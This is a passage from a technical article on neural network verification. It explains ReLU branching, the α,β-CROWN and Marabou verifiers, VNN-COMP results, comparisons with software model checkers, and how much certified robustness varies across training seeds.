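- **On:** u is at least 1.05, so the first neuron is also on and only the third is undecided. Its upper line is now 0.733·(u − 1.05), and t is at most (u − 1.01) − 2·(u − 1.05) + 0.733·(u − 1.05). This is largest at u = 1.05, where it is 0.04, so the margin is again at least 0.2.

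Two cases prove the square robust. The exact case split in the fifth section needed four.

With k = 50, both cases give a lower bound of −1, so the verifier has to branch again or find a counterexample. Most tools use an attack to search for a counterexample before attempting a proof. Once branching has fixed every ReLU, only linear programs remain, so the method is complete if it solves them exactly.

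A verifier can also branch by cutting an input's range in half, which works best when there are few inputs. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, does this on small problems and splits ReLUs on larger networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

### α,β-CROWN and Marabou

α,β-CROWN takes its name from two sets of numbers that it tunes. The α values are the slopes of the lower lines, and the verifier adjusts them by gradient ascent. The β values carry the branch conditions into the bound. In the "off" case above, 1.05 − u is never negative, so we can add β·(1.05 − u) to an upper bound without making it wrong. If we set h2 to zero but keep the old lines for the other two neurons, the bound is 0.75·(u − 0.8), which reaches 0.30. Adding 0.75·(1.05 − u) reduces it to 0.1875 everywhere.

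This is still too weak for a proof. Our proof succeeded because we also recalculated each neuron's range after the split. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) presents a framework for this kind of tightening, which α,β-CROWN added in 2025. Its developers say it cut the running time by more than half on one class of control problems.

These calculations are mostly matrix arithmetic, so a graphics processor can work on many branches at once. *Beta-CROWN* reports a speedup of up to a thousand times over earlier methods that solved a linear program for every branch.

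Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, is closer to an SMT solver. It is built around a solver for linear constraints and splits a ReLU into cases only when necessary.

### Results from VNN-COMP

Researchers have compared tools for verifying neural networks every year since 2020 at VNN-COMP, where each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. α,β-CROWN has won every year from 2021 through 2026. Marabou was not ranked in 2025 or 2026.

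*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 tasks in the main track, or 95 per cent. NeuralSAT came second with 2,437. Two-fifths of the tasks came from very small sentence classifiers, and without them α,β-CROWN solved 92 per cent. The table shows some of its results, including two benchmarks from the secondary track (the vision transformers and VGG-16).

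| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 175 of 200 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | at most 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |

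The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The VGG-16 tasks range from changing one pixel to changing all of them, and the easier ones leave most of the network fixed. The transformers are much smaller, but they contain nonlinear operations that are harder to bound than ReLU.

The shares solved also don't apply to randomly chosen images. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmarks for the transformers and the two groups of colour photographs, and left out images that simple linear bounds could certify. For the transformers, it also left out images on which an attack succeeded.

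α,β-CROWN had no wrong answers in the main track. The counts for the other tools depend on how strictly the organisers replayed counterexamples, because some violated the property on one machine but not on another. With no tolerance for rounding, NeuralSAT had 5 wrong answers and CORA, a verifier from Munich, had 2. With a tolerance of 10^−6, they had 17 and 20.

The stricter count is too low. In one benchmark, all 50 tasks have a hidden counterexample, but NeuralSAT reported 12 of them as robust and CORA reported 18. These errors appear only in the second count.

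Another tool, NNV, reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 images as robust, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 of NNV's verdicts conflict with a counterexample. The second count includes 19 wrong verdicts for NNV. NNV has a mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees on larger networks, which may explain these verdicts.

SobolBox samples points and reports "robust" when its estimated output range contains no violation. Its developer acknowledges that these verdicts are unsound. SobolBox had 55 wrong answers without tolerance and 437 with it.

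The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,373 tasks in the main track, with an average time limit of about 140 seconds. Vibecheck came second, and its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues also describe a new rule that a counterexample's input must lie exactly inside the permitted range. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10^−4, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't be used to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

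### The same networks in a model checker

ACAS Xu allows a fairly direct comparison. FANNet+ had two hours for each of 180 combinations of property and network. It timed out on 106 and checked only part of the input domain on the others. In 2025, three VNN-COMP tools covered the whole domain and decided all 180 combinations, plus six further tasks, within 116 seconds each. One of them, nnenum, used no graphics processor. The machines differed, but faster hardware alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

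The other FANNet results are harder to compare. FANNet's largest full robustness check was on a network with 622 parameters, which is smaller than nearly all the networks in the competition. The check covered only whole percentages of noise, whereas a dedicated verifier would normally treat the noise as a real number and so cover the fractional values too.

Software model checkers check a different property, because they analyse 32-bit arithmetic rather than real numbers. In tests by Manino and colleagues, they solved only a small share of the control networks, even though these had just 64 to 256 neurons per layer. This is partly because modelling every rounding step takes a lot of computation, which VNN-COMP tools usually avoid.

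### Networks built to be robust

When every verifier times out on a task, nobody learns whether the network was robust. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr et al., 2026) therefore tests five verifiers on 225 tasks constructed so that robustness could be proved by hand, giving each verifier ten minutes per task.

| Construction | Tasks | α,β-CROWN | Marabou |
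|---|---|---|---|
| Radius just below the exact limit | 31 | 19 | 19 |
| Paired neurons in a convolutional network | 46 | 36 | 34 |
| Pairs with at least one neuron always on | 14 | 13 | 2 |
| Worst point at a corner | 22 | 19 | 12 |
| Constant output throughout the ball | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Layers that shrink perturbations | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Attention layers | 35 | 35 | not supported |
| Polynomial networks | 22 | 16 | not supported |

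α,β-CROWN solved 193 of the 225, or 86 per cent. Marabou solved 122 of the 168 it supported. Most of α,β-CROWN's failures were probably timeouts, judging by the average running times. The tests ran on a processor with 32 cores and no graphics processor, so α,β-CROWN lacked the hardware it relies on in the competition. Marabou did better on one existing benchmark of convolutional networks, where it solved 20 of 30 tasks and α,β-CROWN solved 15.

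The paired neurons show how an easy proof can be hard for a verifier to find. Each pair computes a difference such as

ReLU(s + 0.1) − ReLU(s − 0.1),

which is never negative, because ReLU never decreases. If s ranges from −1 to 1 and we bound the two neurons with separate lines, the best lower limit is −0.405. Suppose the margin is 0.1 plus the average of 100 such differences, each with its own s. The margin is then always at least 0.1, but the linear bound is −0.305. Resolving one pair by branching raises the bound by only about 0.004, so the verifier has to resolve at least 76 pairs, and the number of cases can double with each one.

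In the corner tasks, each rival's score is a positively weighted sum of ReLUs. Such a score is highest at a corner of the box, so checking the corners proves robustness. Verifiers that bound each neuron separately don't use this fact.

The first row of the table shows the results of a precision test. Troxell and colleagues calculated each network's exact robustness radius with integer programming, then set ε slightly below it. In the running example with k = 50, the smallest margin is only 0.0015 when ε is 0.999 × 0.015. With ε at 0.999 of the exact radius, several verifiers reported counterexamples that don't exist, mainly because of their numerical tolerances.

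A separate test used radii slightly above the exact limit, where the networks are not robust. It exposed a more serious error in one popular verifier, which mishandled conditions joined by "or" and reported some of these networks as robust. Local robustness with several classes uses such a condition, since a point is a counterexample if any rival class scores highest there. The developers have since fixed the bug.

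### How much a robustness figure varies

Researchers often summarise a network by its certified robustness, the share of test images for which a verifier proves robustness at a given radius. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* shows that this share can depend heavily on the random seed used in training. The study used ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their seed, and all reached about 99.4 per cent accuracy. It ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

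| Radius | Average share certified | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The largest gap in certified robustness between two networks was 83 percentage points, although their accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. On a second data set, photographs of the Martian surface used for detecting frost, the standard deviation of certified robustness was at most 11.8 points.

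A verifier may fail to certify an image because a counterexample exists or because it ran out of time, so some of this variation could come from differences in how easy the networks are to verify rather than how robust they are.

The study also lists 11 papers that report improvements in certified robustness of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals. The comparison is only suggestive, because the methods in those papers are designed to improve certified robustness, while the ten MNIST networks had ordinary training, whose results may vary more. Still, a gain of a few points from one training run is weak evidence that a method works.

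One response is to train several networks and keep the one with the best score. The proofs for that network remain valid, but they cover only the tested images. When the researchers split the 100 MNIST images into two halves, networks that scored well on one half also scored well on the other, with a correlation above 0.96. On the Mars images the correlation was as low as 0.31, so a high score there is a poor predictor of how a network will score on new photographs.

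A robustness radius for each image is more informative than the share of images proved robust at one ε. In the table above, the typical image on an average network has a certified radius of about 0.007. Measuring a radius takes several proofs per image, which is why Elsaleh and colleagues could determine so few of their MNIST radii.

Their verifier saves work by reusing conflicts, which are combinations of neuron states it has shown to be impossible. If no input in a ball produces a combination, no input in a smaller ball with the same centre does either. In the example, u is at most 1.05 at ε = 0.025, so the third neuron can't be on. The verifier can reuse that result for the test at 0.0125, but not for one at 0.05, where u reaches 1.1. When a test fails during a bisection, all later tests use smaller balls, so the verifier can reuse the conflicts from the failed test in each of them.

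### When a model checker is the better choice

The strongest reason to use a software model checker is that it can check the program that will run. A dedicated verifier instead reads a description of the network, usually in the exchange format ONNX. Most of these verifiers treat the network as a function of real numbers, so floating-point errors in the deployed code can invalidate the proof. PyRAT is partly an exception, because its developers claim that it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Model checkers, however, need the source code of every library the program calls, which ESBMC and CBMC did not always have in the studies described earlier.

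Model checkers also accept a wider range of properties. A user can write any condition in C and assert it, or describe behaviour over time in temporal logic. VNN-COMP's original format was much narrower. In one benchmark, a network predicts how to run a power grid, and the properties involve sines and cosines that the format could not express. Kaulen and colleagues report that the researchers who proposed the benchmark had to build the calculation into the network as extra layers.

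That advantage is shrinking because the new version of the format, released in 2026, allows nonlinear conditions and properties that compare several networks or several runs of one network. One of its first benchmarks tests whether ACAS Xu networks respond monotonically to their inputs.

A network is often a small part of a larger program, and a model checker can analyse the code around it. The same tools compete on ordinary software at SV-COMP. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C Java and SV LIB* (2026) describes the latest edition, which covered C and Java and included a demonstration category for concurrent C programs. Some dedicated verifiers, such as CORA and NNV, can also analyse more than a single pass through the network. They can check a network that controls a physical system, such as a car that must keep a safe distance, but they model that system with equations rather than analysing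 the controller's full source code.

The main drawback of model checkers is that they scale poorly, as the ACAS Xu results show. They are not currently a realistic option for an image classifier with thousands of inputs.

The other problem is encoding the network. A VNN-COMP tool loads the ONNX file that the training software exports, while nuXmv users have to write out every weight and neuron in its input language. A script can generate the code, but someone has to test the script. Dedicated tools have encoding problems too, because the original property format had no precise grammar. Every team wrote its own parser, and the parsers differed in what they accepted.

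For a large network inside a control program, it may be best to combine a dedicated verifier with a model checker. The verifier proves that the network's output stays within some range for every input in a box. The model checker then replaces the network with an unknown value in that range and checks the rest of the program. The result is sound if the range is wide enough to include the deployed network's rounding errors and the program never passes the network an input outside the box. The model checker can check the second condition with an assertion just before the call to the network.
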